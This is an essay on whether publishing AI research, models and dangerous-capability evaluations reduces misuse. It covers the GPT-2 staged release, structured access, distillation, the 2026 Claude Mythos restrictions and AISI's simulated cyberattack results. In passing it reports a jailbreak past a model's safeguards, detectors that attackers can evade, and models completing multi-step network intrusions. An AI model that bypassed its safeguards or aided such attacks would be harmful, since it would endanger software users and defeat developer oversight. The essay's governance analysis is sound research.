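# Does publishing AI research and evaluations reduce misuse? What AI governance scholars argue

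## Judging whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publication norms are the habits and rules that researchers in a field follow when deciding what to share, with whom and when. Researchers in most fields share nearly everything, but those in some fields hold back because a result that helps one reader build a defence can help another do harm. Nuclear engineers, virologists and cryptographers have long disagreed about what to withhold. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers began to consider the question seriously in 2019, after the laboratory OpenAI declined to release a program that wrote convincing English.

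Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford, set out a general way to judge a publication's effect on misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They call the net effect on harm from misuse the "security value of disclosure", leaving aside the publication's other benefits. The value is positive if publishing prevents more harm than it enables. That depends on the knowledge's offence-defence balance, meaning how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. The term "offence-defence balance" comes from international relations, where scholars ask the same question about weapons such as machine guns.

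### The dispute over GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network trained on internet text to predict the next word, so it can continue any passage a user types in. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 and released a small version with 117 million parameters (also called weights), the numerical values that a network learns in training. It withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abusive posts.

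Shevlane (2023), in *The artefacts of intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes how the arrangement worked. OpenAI, which settled on the name "staged release" in May, planned to release larger versions one at a time, watch for misuse of each, and use what it saw to guide the next release. It released a version with 774 million parameters by August and the full model in November. Its review that month found that the machine-written disinformation it had feared had not yet appeared on public platforms.

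OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first and the public later. The critics also drew on computer security. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, led the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news and also detects it. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers pointed out that the largest Grover model cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. Zellers also argued that defenders needed a strong generator to practise against, just as security engineers study the attacks they expect. The team published its code and smaller models and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups. Zellers considered structured access, in which researchers query a model through an interface without holding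 its weights, but expected it either to allow misuse or to hamper work on defences.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI on the ground that language models like OpenAI's were not dangerous. His argument changed when Salesforce released CTRL, its own 1.6-billion-parameter model. *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, published by Salesforce, treated the danger as a reason for openness, arguing that researchers, as in information security, need access to the tools to expose malicious uses and guard against them.

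In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students at Brown University had replicated OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model with no previous experience of language modelling, at a cost of about $50,000 in cloud computing. If they could do this, so could many other people, and withholding the model protected nobody. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students, also told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was taking several months.

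### Why publishing software flaws tends to help defenders

In computer security, these arguments are mostly sound. A programmer can often write a patch for a flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates, or at once if the flaw is in a website. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw without help, since software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Attackers therefore learn little from publication that they could not have found themselves, while defenders can easily fix the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe still endorse publication only after the software's maker has had time to prepare the patch.

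Many hotels and office buildings use a system in which each door has its own key and one master key opens them all. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a method for working out the master key from any single ordinary key. Blaze acknowledged that nothing simple would fully stop the attack short of giving up master keys. Building owners like master keys, and someone would have to change the locks by hand, door by door, across the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but Blaze had followed the customs of computer security, where flaws are easier to fix.

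### The framework as a series of questions

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is in effect a checklist for deciding which of these situations new research resembles. An author or a whole field would work through it roughly as follows.

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? This is counterfactual possession. An attacker might discover the method alone, or learn it from another attacker who did. The likelier that is, the less harm publication adds.
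2. Could attackers absorb and apply it? They have to come across the work and understand it. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without money and further expertise. Defensive knowledge can also change sides, as when the design of a detector shows people how to get past it.
3. Would defenders get the knowledge anyway? Sounding the alarm is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses. It adds nothing when everyone can already see the one obvious way to misuse a technology.
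4. Could defenders absorb and apply it? A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.
5. How many more people or organisations will look for a solution because of the publication?
6. Does an effective solution exist? The weakness may be too deep in the system to remove, or the attack too powerful for any defence.
7. What does it cost to spread the solution? One company can change a website centrally. Changing locks or social customs takes the cooperation of millions.

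The answers count for more when the potential harm is larger. They also differ by type of release, so Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several: the basic insight alone, or the insight with code, or with data, trained weights or an easy-to-use tool. (Test results about a model's dangerous abilities have hazards of their own.)

Questions 1 and 2 together identify the people for whom publication matters most, who can apply published knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Attackers above it do not need the publication, and those below it cannot use it. The width of the zone depends on what is published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced a result, the zone includes nearly every skilled attacker. If the publication includes ready-made attack code, the zone extends to amateurs. One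 paper can have several zones, because an original insight mostly helps experts, code helps the less expert, and trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people want to use a harmful method. Twenty could discover it alone, 30 could use it only if someone published it, and 50 could not use it even then. Each active attacker does 10 units of harm. If the method stays secret, the 20 who discover it do 200 units of harm. Publication adds the 30 who needed it published, raising the potential harm to 500 units, but it also prompts someone to build a defence.

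| | Active attackers | Share of harm the defence removes | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 20 | none | 200 |
| Publication, software patch (95% effective, 90% adopted) | 50 | 85.5% | 72.5 |
| Publication, defence against voice impersonation (50% effective, 30% adopted) | 50 | 15% | 425 |

The share of harm a defence removes is its effectiveness multiplied by its adoption rate. Publishing the software flaw cuts harm by almost two thirds, while publishing the voice method more than doubles it. Publishing makes no difference to total harm if the defence removes 60% of it, since the remaining 40% of 500 is 200, the same as without publication.

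To offset the harm from publication, a defence must remove a share of the total harm equal to the share of active attackers who needed the publication. Here that is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If only 5 people needed it and 20 did not, removing a fifth of the harm would be enough. Zellers and the Brown students in effect argued that the Goldilocks zone for GPT-2 was nearly empty. If so, even a poor defence justifies release.

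The calculation is too favourable to publication in one respect, because it assumes that attackers are equally likely to target protected and unprotected people. In practice, they can seek out the 70% who never adopted the defence.

### Why AI research may come out worse

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws. Their main reason is that defences against AI misuse are hard to build and spread. AI automates things that people do, so its misuse tends to exploit the ways people deal with one another. They cite a fraud reported in 2019, in which criminals used synthetic speech to pose as a company's chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. People cannot change that habit quickly, and they would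 lose something useful if they gave it up. Some researchers had suggested simply warning the public about machine-written text. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and can lead people to doubt true information.

Automatic detection could help defenders, and Zellers put a lot of faith in it. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92–97% accuracy, depending on assumptions about the adversary. But attackers can use the detector too. When Grover's developers discarded the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them. Even a detector that works may be impractical. Screening telephone calls for cloned voices could mean monitoring private conversations, paying for a lot of computation and flagging innocent callers.

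Whether publication helps attackers more also depends on what defenders already know. The defender is often a large platform such as Facebook, which employs its own AI researchers and is well placed to reach the relevant insight first. In the invented example, suppose that defenders would have built and distributed the software patch without any publication. Secrecy then leads to 29 units of harm instead of 200, and publication, at 72.5, becomes the worse choice even for software.

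Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one should consider all the potential wrongdoers, including the many with less talent and computing power, rather than only the most capable. They are responding to the common argument that secrecy is pointless because state propaganda agencies may be as well supplied with researchers as those withholding the work. They also advise judging a line of research by what it will lead to. Within seven months of GPT-2's announcement, Grover let users set a headline and CTRL let them choose a style, although critics had said GPT-2's output was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda.

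The argument about social habits is persuasive for impersonation and fake text, but it is weaker where people use AI to attack software, because the remedy there is again a patch. "A significant fraction of cases" is about the strongest claim the reasoning supports, and Shevlane and Dafoe do not estimate the size of that fraction.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

In the most disputable step of their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should disregard the argument that withholding a result changes nothing because another group will soon publish it. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

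The invented example shows why they want this. Publishing the voice method adds 225 units of harm compared with secrecy. Suppose five laboratories have the method and each is sure that the other four will publish. Each counts its own contribution as zero, so all five publish and none of them accounts for the 225 units. Since every laboratory can excuse itself this way, the reasoning cannot be a good guide for the field.

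But one author cannot stop others from publishing. If four of the five laboratories will publish regardless, the fifth prevents no harm by staying silent, gives up the credit, and perhaps deprives defenders of some help. The rule also treats scientists and attackers differently, since the framework does count the chance that attackers will discover a method on their own. This difference makes sense only if scientists respond to shared norms and attackers do not, and whether scientists do respond is an empirical question.

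The case of GPT-2 provides some evidence on both sides. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 model and planned to release it unless someone could change his mind. OpenAI's policy head explained the possible misuses in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that the episode could help establish a custom of caution before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy immediately decided not to release it. The replica turned out to be much weaker than the original, so he gave up little by withholding it. Several companies waited as well. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the fears were overblown but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues.

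The Brown students released their model in August and Salesforce released CTRL in September, both without consulting OpenAI's policy team. A senior OpenAI employee acknowledged that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2 in November. Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed malicious actors' ability to download a comparable model by about four to seven months.

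Replication was also less inevitable than it looked, because Google could have refused to supply the computing. Grover, CTRL, Leahy's model and the Brown model all ran on Google's cloud service. Google gave Leahy and the Brown students the computing free, and Gokaslan thought the company wanted to show off its chips. The Brown project used about $500,000 worth, mostly on trial runs that proved unnecessary, and Gokaslan believed a patient person could have managed on under $10,000.

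The field-wide question is the right one for anyone who can influence many decisions at once, such as a conference, a funder or a large company, and for an author whose choice others will notice. But the answer to it can be badly wrong about what a single paper will do. An author outside a small and attentive group has to estimate how long not publishing would delay the spread of the knowledge, and whether defenders would use that time.

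### Limits of the framework, and fraud since 2020

The framework covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe say that a publication with negative security value may still be worth making, because open science also brings economic growth, better research and some outside scrutiny of laboratories. The Brown replication, for example, had a benefit that a security calculation would leave out. To train their model, the students rebuilt OpenAI's unreleased dataset and shared it, and according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month. The framework also sets aside structural effects such as unemployment, and deals with accidents only in an appendix.

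Shevlane and Dafoe also give no measurements or estimates of how many attackers fall in the Goldilocks zone for any technology, or of how well any defence works. However, later data can test parts of their argument, most obviously data on impersonation.

The FBI's annual report on internet crime, published in April 2026, had a section on AI for the first time. The FBI received 22,364 complaints referring to AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives the totals for all internet crime as 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. AI figured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses, and the average loss in those cases, roughly $40,000, was nearly twice the overall average. According to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), the FBI's warnings include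 cloned voices used to request wire transfers and AI-written emails that imitate chief executives. Shevlane and Dafoe took their example of such fraud from a single news story, but it now appears routinely in crime reporting.

The total is a rough measure of impersonation. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of it to investment scams, which leaves about $260 million for everything else, including voice fraud. The total is probably also too low, because victims cannot always tell that a voice was synthetic and most never report the crime to the authorities. In a survey of 5,173 American adults for Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), only 13% of scam victims had reported the crime to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. There is also no trend yet, since 2025 is the first year with an AI category.

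Shevlane and Dafoe's judgement that social habits are difficult to patch has held up. Six years after the fraud they described, criminals were still exploiting the same trust in a familiar voice. The pair's claim about publication is harder to check, because nobody has counted how many of these criminals depended on open research and how many used a commercial product. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports the FBI's advice to the public for defending against such scams, which is to "Take a Beat" and look for red flags before responding.

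## Choosing between releasing a model and controlling access to it

The decisions about GPT-2, Grover and the Brown replica were all about which things to release among the paper, the code, the smaller models and the largest one. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this question is too narrow, because developers have little control over how people use something after releasing it. He wanted developers to ask how to structure people's access to a model, with publication as only one option.

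### Why withholding information is a poor control

Selective disclosure works well for facts. A government can reveal how many warheads it has while keeping their locations secret. Knowledge of how to do something is harder to divide up, because the same instructions serve good and bad uses. Once people know enough to use a technology at all, they can use it for anything. Shevlane saw no level of knowledge at which a user "knows enough to achieve only the beneficial ends".

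Shevlane discusses the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. Its replies were often offensive, so the researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no replies from the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it, including the offensive replies. People determined enough to look for the code may have been more responsible on average, but Shevlane considered this a very imprecise way to control use.

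A developer also cannot take back information after releasing it, even though the harm may become clear only later, when other technologies have appeared or more people want to misuse it. Recipients can pass the information on, so the Grover team had to rely on every research group that received its largest model not to share the files.

### Giving people the tool without the information

A trained model is a file that people can inspect, copy and alter. When run on a suitable computer, it can also perform tasks such as writing an essay or sorting social media posts. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the model for such tasks without giving them the file. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

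Controlling access to a model requires both use controls and controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls determine who can use the model and for what. Some are in the software, such as a filter that checks the model's answers, and others are procedures. To keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls, since someone who can retrain or rebuild the model can leave the safeguards out.

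Developers can try to control access to a model even when it runs on the user's own machine. They can require a licence key, encrypt the weights, or design the model to stop working properly if anyone changes it. Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle", because the user controls the computer and the developer cannot see what happens on it. Some models have to run locally, such as those in self-driving cars, which cannot depend on an internet connection.

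A developer that offers a model through a cloud service never gives out a copy of it. The developer can monitor requests, limit their number, give some customers more access than others, and block anyone who breaks the rules. It can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane presents this as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, nobody can reverse them.

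GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, was an early example of controlled access. OpenAI offered it in 2020 only through a website and an interface for other companies' software. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, including writing social media posts. It also preferred narrow products to open-ended ones, so a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. To keep it on topic, its developer could add sample questions and answers to each request, including one in which the model declines to talk about politics. OpenAI could read the requests and notice if the product became broader than promised.

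Many university laboratories cannot afford to run a service that controls access to their models. Shevlane suggested a shared host for many developers' models, with expert staff to decide who could use which models.

### How much time access control can buy

Shevlane's controls can stop people from copying a particular model, but a rival could still train an equally good one independently. Other scholars therefore treat restricted access mainly as a way to delay the spread of comparable models.

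In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper led from GovAI, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. They expected this to change for some coming models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and if the developer publishes a corrected version, criminals have good reason to keep the old one. They advised against openly releasing those coming models "at least initially", and said that release might become safe as society grew more resilient. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put more weight on resilience in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controlling who has a technology becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that this control obstructs good uses as well as bad ones.

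Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave the fullest account of the time limit in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner points out that training the most advanced model costs more every year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Misuse depends on the fixed level, since a model that can help a novice attack a power grid remains dangerous after better models appear. Toner argues by analogy that if a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, controls would become more intrusive and less effective, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

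Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it becomes widely available. Governments and companies can use this time to help infrastructure operators improve their security, build defensive software with the best models and plan for recovery. Toner favours limited delays to open release because they lengthen the buffer, and objects only to aiming to deny access permanently. She concedes that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

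In computer security, open-weight models now trail the best closed models by months. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the two kinds in 2026 on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the overall gap, including tests on simulated networks, at four to seven months. Shevlane gave the same estimate for how long staged release delayed access to a model like GPT-2. That is enough time to fix many programs, but probably not to rebuild an electricity company's computer systems.

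### Claude Mythos and the June export order

In April 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, tried to use such a buffer. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and had already found thousands of them. According to *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, to give defenders "a head start". It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

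Limiting Mythos Preview to selected defenders was a procedural use control, and it was fairly successful because they could work on their software while the public had no access. If the gap that AISI measured persisted, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November, though AISI cautioned that its result did not predict how future open models would perform. Defenders also have to patch the flaws they find. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions outages in the United States that November, which seemed to result partly from widespread patching of flaws found by AI.

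On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos with added software controls, and passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Zellers had foreseen a choice between allowing misuse and hampering defenders. Anthropic tried to avoid that choice by running two services, one with strict safeguards and one for vetted users, and was still running both in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, available only to vetted organisations, with data retained for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A developer could not restrict access this way once people had downloaded the weights.

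The software controls soon proved imperfect. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that Amazon told White House officials on 12 June about a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. That day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the updated restricted model. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. It would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company shut both models down for everyone.

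Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test future models before release, and would work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for jailbreak severity. OpenAI had also been under pressure. The German broadcaster DW reported a request that it limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

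The episode confirmed Shevlane's claim that a developer can withdraw a cloud model, since Anthropic did so worldwide on the day of the order. But the government chose a poor use control, because nationality does little to predict whether someone will misuse a model. Anthropic also could not readily sort its users by nationality, so a rule aimed at foreigners cut off American defenders as well.

### Who should decide on access

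One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in developers. They decide who gets which abilities, they may answer to nobody for those decisions, and they have a product to sell. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children.

He also doubted that open release spreads power in the way its supporters suppose. He drew on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between the freedom to do something and power over what others do. If everyone in a town can download a face-recognition program, each resident is free to use it, but none gains control over whether the police or a stalker uses it. Wide availability can even favour people who are already powerful. Handcuffs are easy to buy, yet they mostly help police officers, who have the legal authority to make arrests. Similarly,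 an employee cannot simply decide to use workplace surveillance software on the boss.

The distinction is sound, but it undervalues the freedom of people who have their own copy of a model. They can keep using it without anyone's permission, whereas Fable's users lost access overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. The Stimson Center made a similar objection on 29 June, while the export controls were still in force. It argued that restrictions concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies, and that officials could use them to discipline companies they dislike. Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon after refusing to let it use the company's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The think tank added that foreign governments, having seen that the United States could cut them off, might turn to Chinese models.

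This weakens Shevlane's first reply, because the objection also concerns the government's power. Public rules would address the objection better if officials set them in advance and had to justify each use.

The Stimson Center also argues that restricting access diverts money and attention from resilience, such as faster patching. It points to proposed cuts of $700 million at the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Toner would agree that resilience is needed, but it is doubtful that restricting access takes resources away from it. Project Glasswing restricted a model and paid for defensive work at the same time, and the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

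### Distillation, open models and resold access

In his chapter, Shevlane identified model stealing as a threat to structured access, because users might train a new model on the answers of an existing one. He suggested limiting the number of requests. The technique is now usually called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models to distill them, in breach of its terms.

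In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of making distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The firms were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusation as an attack on China's AI development. Toner had told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers kept up. Distillation cannot reproduce a whole model, but it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training. She based her estimate on public information, which she said left the size of the effect unclear.

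Cloud access therefore protected the weights, as Shevlane expected, but only partly prevented reproduction. This affects misuse because a new model can acquire the original's abilities without the original's controls on use. The two open-weight models in AISI's comparison came from Z.AI and DeepSeek, which are both on the agencies' list, though nobody has shown how much of the models' skill at cyberattacks came from distillation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

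Toner told the Senate that companies monitor for misuse with "mixed success", and that stricter measures would also flag legitimate customers. Fable at first gave suspected distillers weaker answers without telling them. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible within two days. In September the agencies nonetheless recommended quietly altering answers to suspected distillers. A contributor to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that companies' technical defences have failed and that the government must act. Toner warns that focusing on distillation could take resources away from detecting cyberattacks.

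Johnson reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. An open model has no provider to monitor requests or block users. When access is resold, the provider still runs the model and can cut the user off, but its vetting has failed because it does not know who that user is. Better identity checks could reduce resale but would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

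None of the weaknesses was new, and the agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers did not need Mythos's rare ability to find unknown flaws, so these attacks are poor evidence that the restrictions on the model failed. They fit Toner's argument better, because many victims could have fixed the flaws earlier, and a longer buffer would not have helped those who did not install the available patches.

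### Access for outside researchers

Open release lets anyone study a model, so structured access has to give researchers another way to do so. Shevlane proposed special logins for researchers and a system in which the developer runs their analysis code on the model and sends back the results. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for outsiders who test whether a model can do serious harm. They consider how far these evaluators can see into the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get.

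| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internal workings, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

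The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. More time helps them rerun tests and correct mistakes, including overestimates of the danger. Evaluators often get only days. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest period Charnock and colleagues consider is more than 20 working days.

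Deeper access also creates risks. An evaluator might leak a model's design, take know-how to a competitor or, in an extreme case, misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms, as other industries do. Even white-box analysis can run through an interface, so the evaluator need not receive the weights. Closing an evaluator's account does not erase what the evaluator has learned, so companies have to rely on contracts and trust to protect that knowledge.

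## Deciding which parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation to publish

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued for testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting those tests. The 21 authors, including Dafoe, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI and several other institutions. The tests would cover a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, help build weapons or speed up AI development. The researchers also warned that sharing material from the tests could spread those abilities, and they advised care with four kinds of material: trained models, elicitation techniques, test datasets and results.

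### What each kind of material gives away

To learn how dangerous a model could become, evaluators sometimes train one to be dangerous. Anyone who obtains that model gets its dangerous abilities without having to pay for the training or know how to do it. Shevlane and colleagues worry more about evaluators whose training methods are original enough for an academic conference than about those who use off-the-shelf methods. They compare the original work to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities to study it, and say such work may require very high security.

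Elicitation techniques are ways of prompting or further training a model so that it shows its full ability in a test. Evaluators need them because models can have abilities that nobody has noticed. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. Publishing such a technique in effect upgrades every similar model already in circulation, including open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Shevlane and colleagues advise most caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find, because attackers are least likely to discover these on their own (low "counterfactual possession").

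Someone who has an open-weight model and some computing power, but no experts to write hacking exercises, could train the model on a published hacking test. Publication can also make a test unreliable, because developers may train on it, either by accident when material posted online ends up in their training data, or deliberately to pass it. A model trained on a test of safe behaviour may pass it and still behave badly elsewhere. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some tests private.

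Results seem harmless by comparison, since a score contains no weights, prompts or exercises.

### Why a bare result can matter

Shevlane and colleagues nevertheless think evaluation results could reveal new offensive technologies and so "spur investment in new weapons programmes", cyberattack programmes or digital repression. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord for the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

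A publication can show that something can be done, which affects whether anyone starts a project to do it, and can also show how, which makes the project cheaper or quicker.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government could spend $100 million on a hacking model that would be worth $300 million if it worked. Officials put the chance of success at 20%, which makes the expected benefit $60 million, so they decline. Then an evaluator reports that another country's model can already do the job, and the officials raise their estimate to 70%. The expected benefit is now $210 million and they go ahead, although they have learned nothing about the method. Publishing part of the method could also have led them to fund the project, by lowering its cost. If the cost had fallen to $50 million, the project would have been worth funding even at a 20% chance of success.

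At the original price, the officials should go ahead once they think the chance of success is above one in three. If they had started at 50%, they would have funded the project already, and the published result would not have changed their decision. A result therefore matters most when it surprises someone who has the money to act on it. For example, a defence ministry that doubted AI could hack anything might change its plans, but a small criminal gang can't do much with a score alone because it can't afford to train a leading model.

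The line between revealing that a model has a capability and revealing how it was achieved is also less clear than the bomb analogy suggests. If evaluators publish which tasks a model passed, where it got stuck and how much computation it used, rivals can learn what to aim for and roughly how much computation they would need. Because AI companies usually want to sell their models, withholding a score may only keep a capability secret until customers try the product.

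Shevlane and colleagues offer an analogy and a plausible mechanism, but no case in which a published AI result started a weapons programme.

### The case for reporting, and the worry about rivals

Some AI governance scholars give four reasons for reporting results. A developer can warn others about a concerning finding before they train a similar system, and regulators could eventually keep a list of banned training methods. If outsiders see a company's argument that a model is safe to release together with the test results, they can criticise that argument. Publication can draw scientists to a problem, as early findings of gender and racial bias in models did. Videos and interactive demonstrations can show policymakers and the public what models can do.

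Most of this requires neither the full test dataset nor the best elicitation techniques. Criticism of a risk assessment is more difficult because critics need to know how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the dangerous ability. If they barely tried, a reassuring result means little. But a precise account of what they tried may also be useful to an attacker.

Reporting could also harm safety by making developers race. If a company shares results before releasing a model, competitors learn that a better product is coming and may rush out their own. Because dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, a competitor may also infer from the results that it has fallen behind, and cut back on safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers promptly tell each other about alignment problems, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, but describe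 the training only in outline. For dangerous abilities, they suggest reporting only that a model has passed a certain threshold, set high to avoid revealing fine detail, and withholding the rest until deployment.

This would hide how far ahead a company is, but it would not deal with the bomb problem, because news that a model has passed a high threshold shows sceptics what is possible. A high threshold also means the warning comes late. "Until deployment" is ambiguous for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders and never put on general sale in that form.

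### What AISI published about Mythos Preview

AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview twice. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the model had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

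AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in development. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also received this checkpoint.

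The two posts divide up as follows under the four kinds of hazardous material.

| Material | What AISI's posts include | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Success counts, average steps completed, comparisons with other models, progress at each level of spending | Records of what the model did in each attempt |
| Test datasets | Names and general purpose of the simulations, number of steps, estimated human time | Files for rebuilding the simulated networks, and the flaws in them |
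| Elicitation techniques | Limits on how much text the model could process, and the use of simple supporting software for shorter tasks | Prompts and the supporting software itself |
| Trained models | Model names | Weights |

The right-hand column describes only the posts, not everything AISI has released. AISI refers readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of The Last Ones, and in June it announced that it was open-sourcing parts of the research software behind its evaluations.

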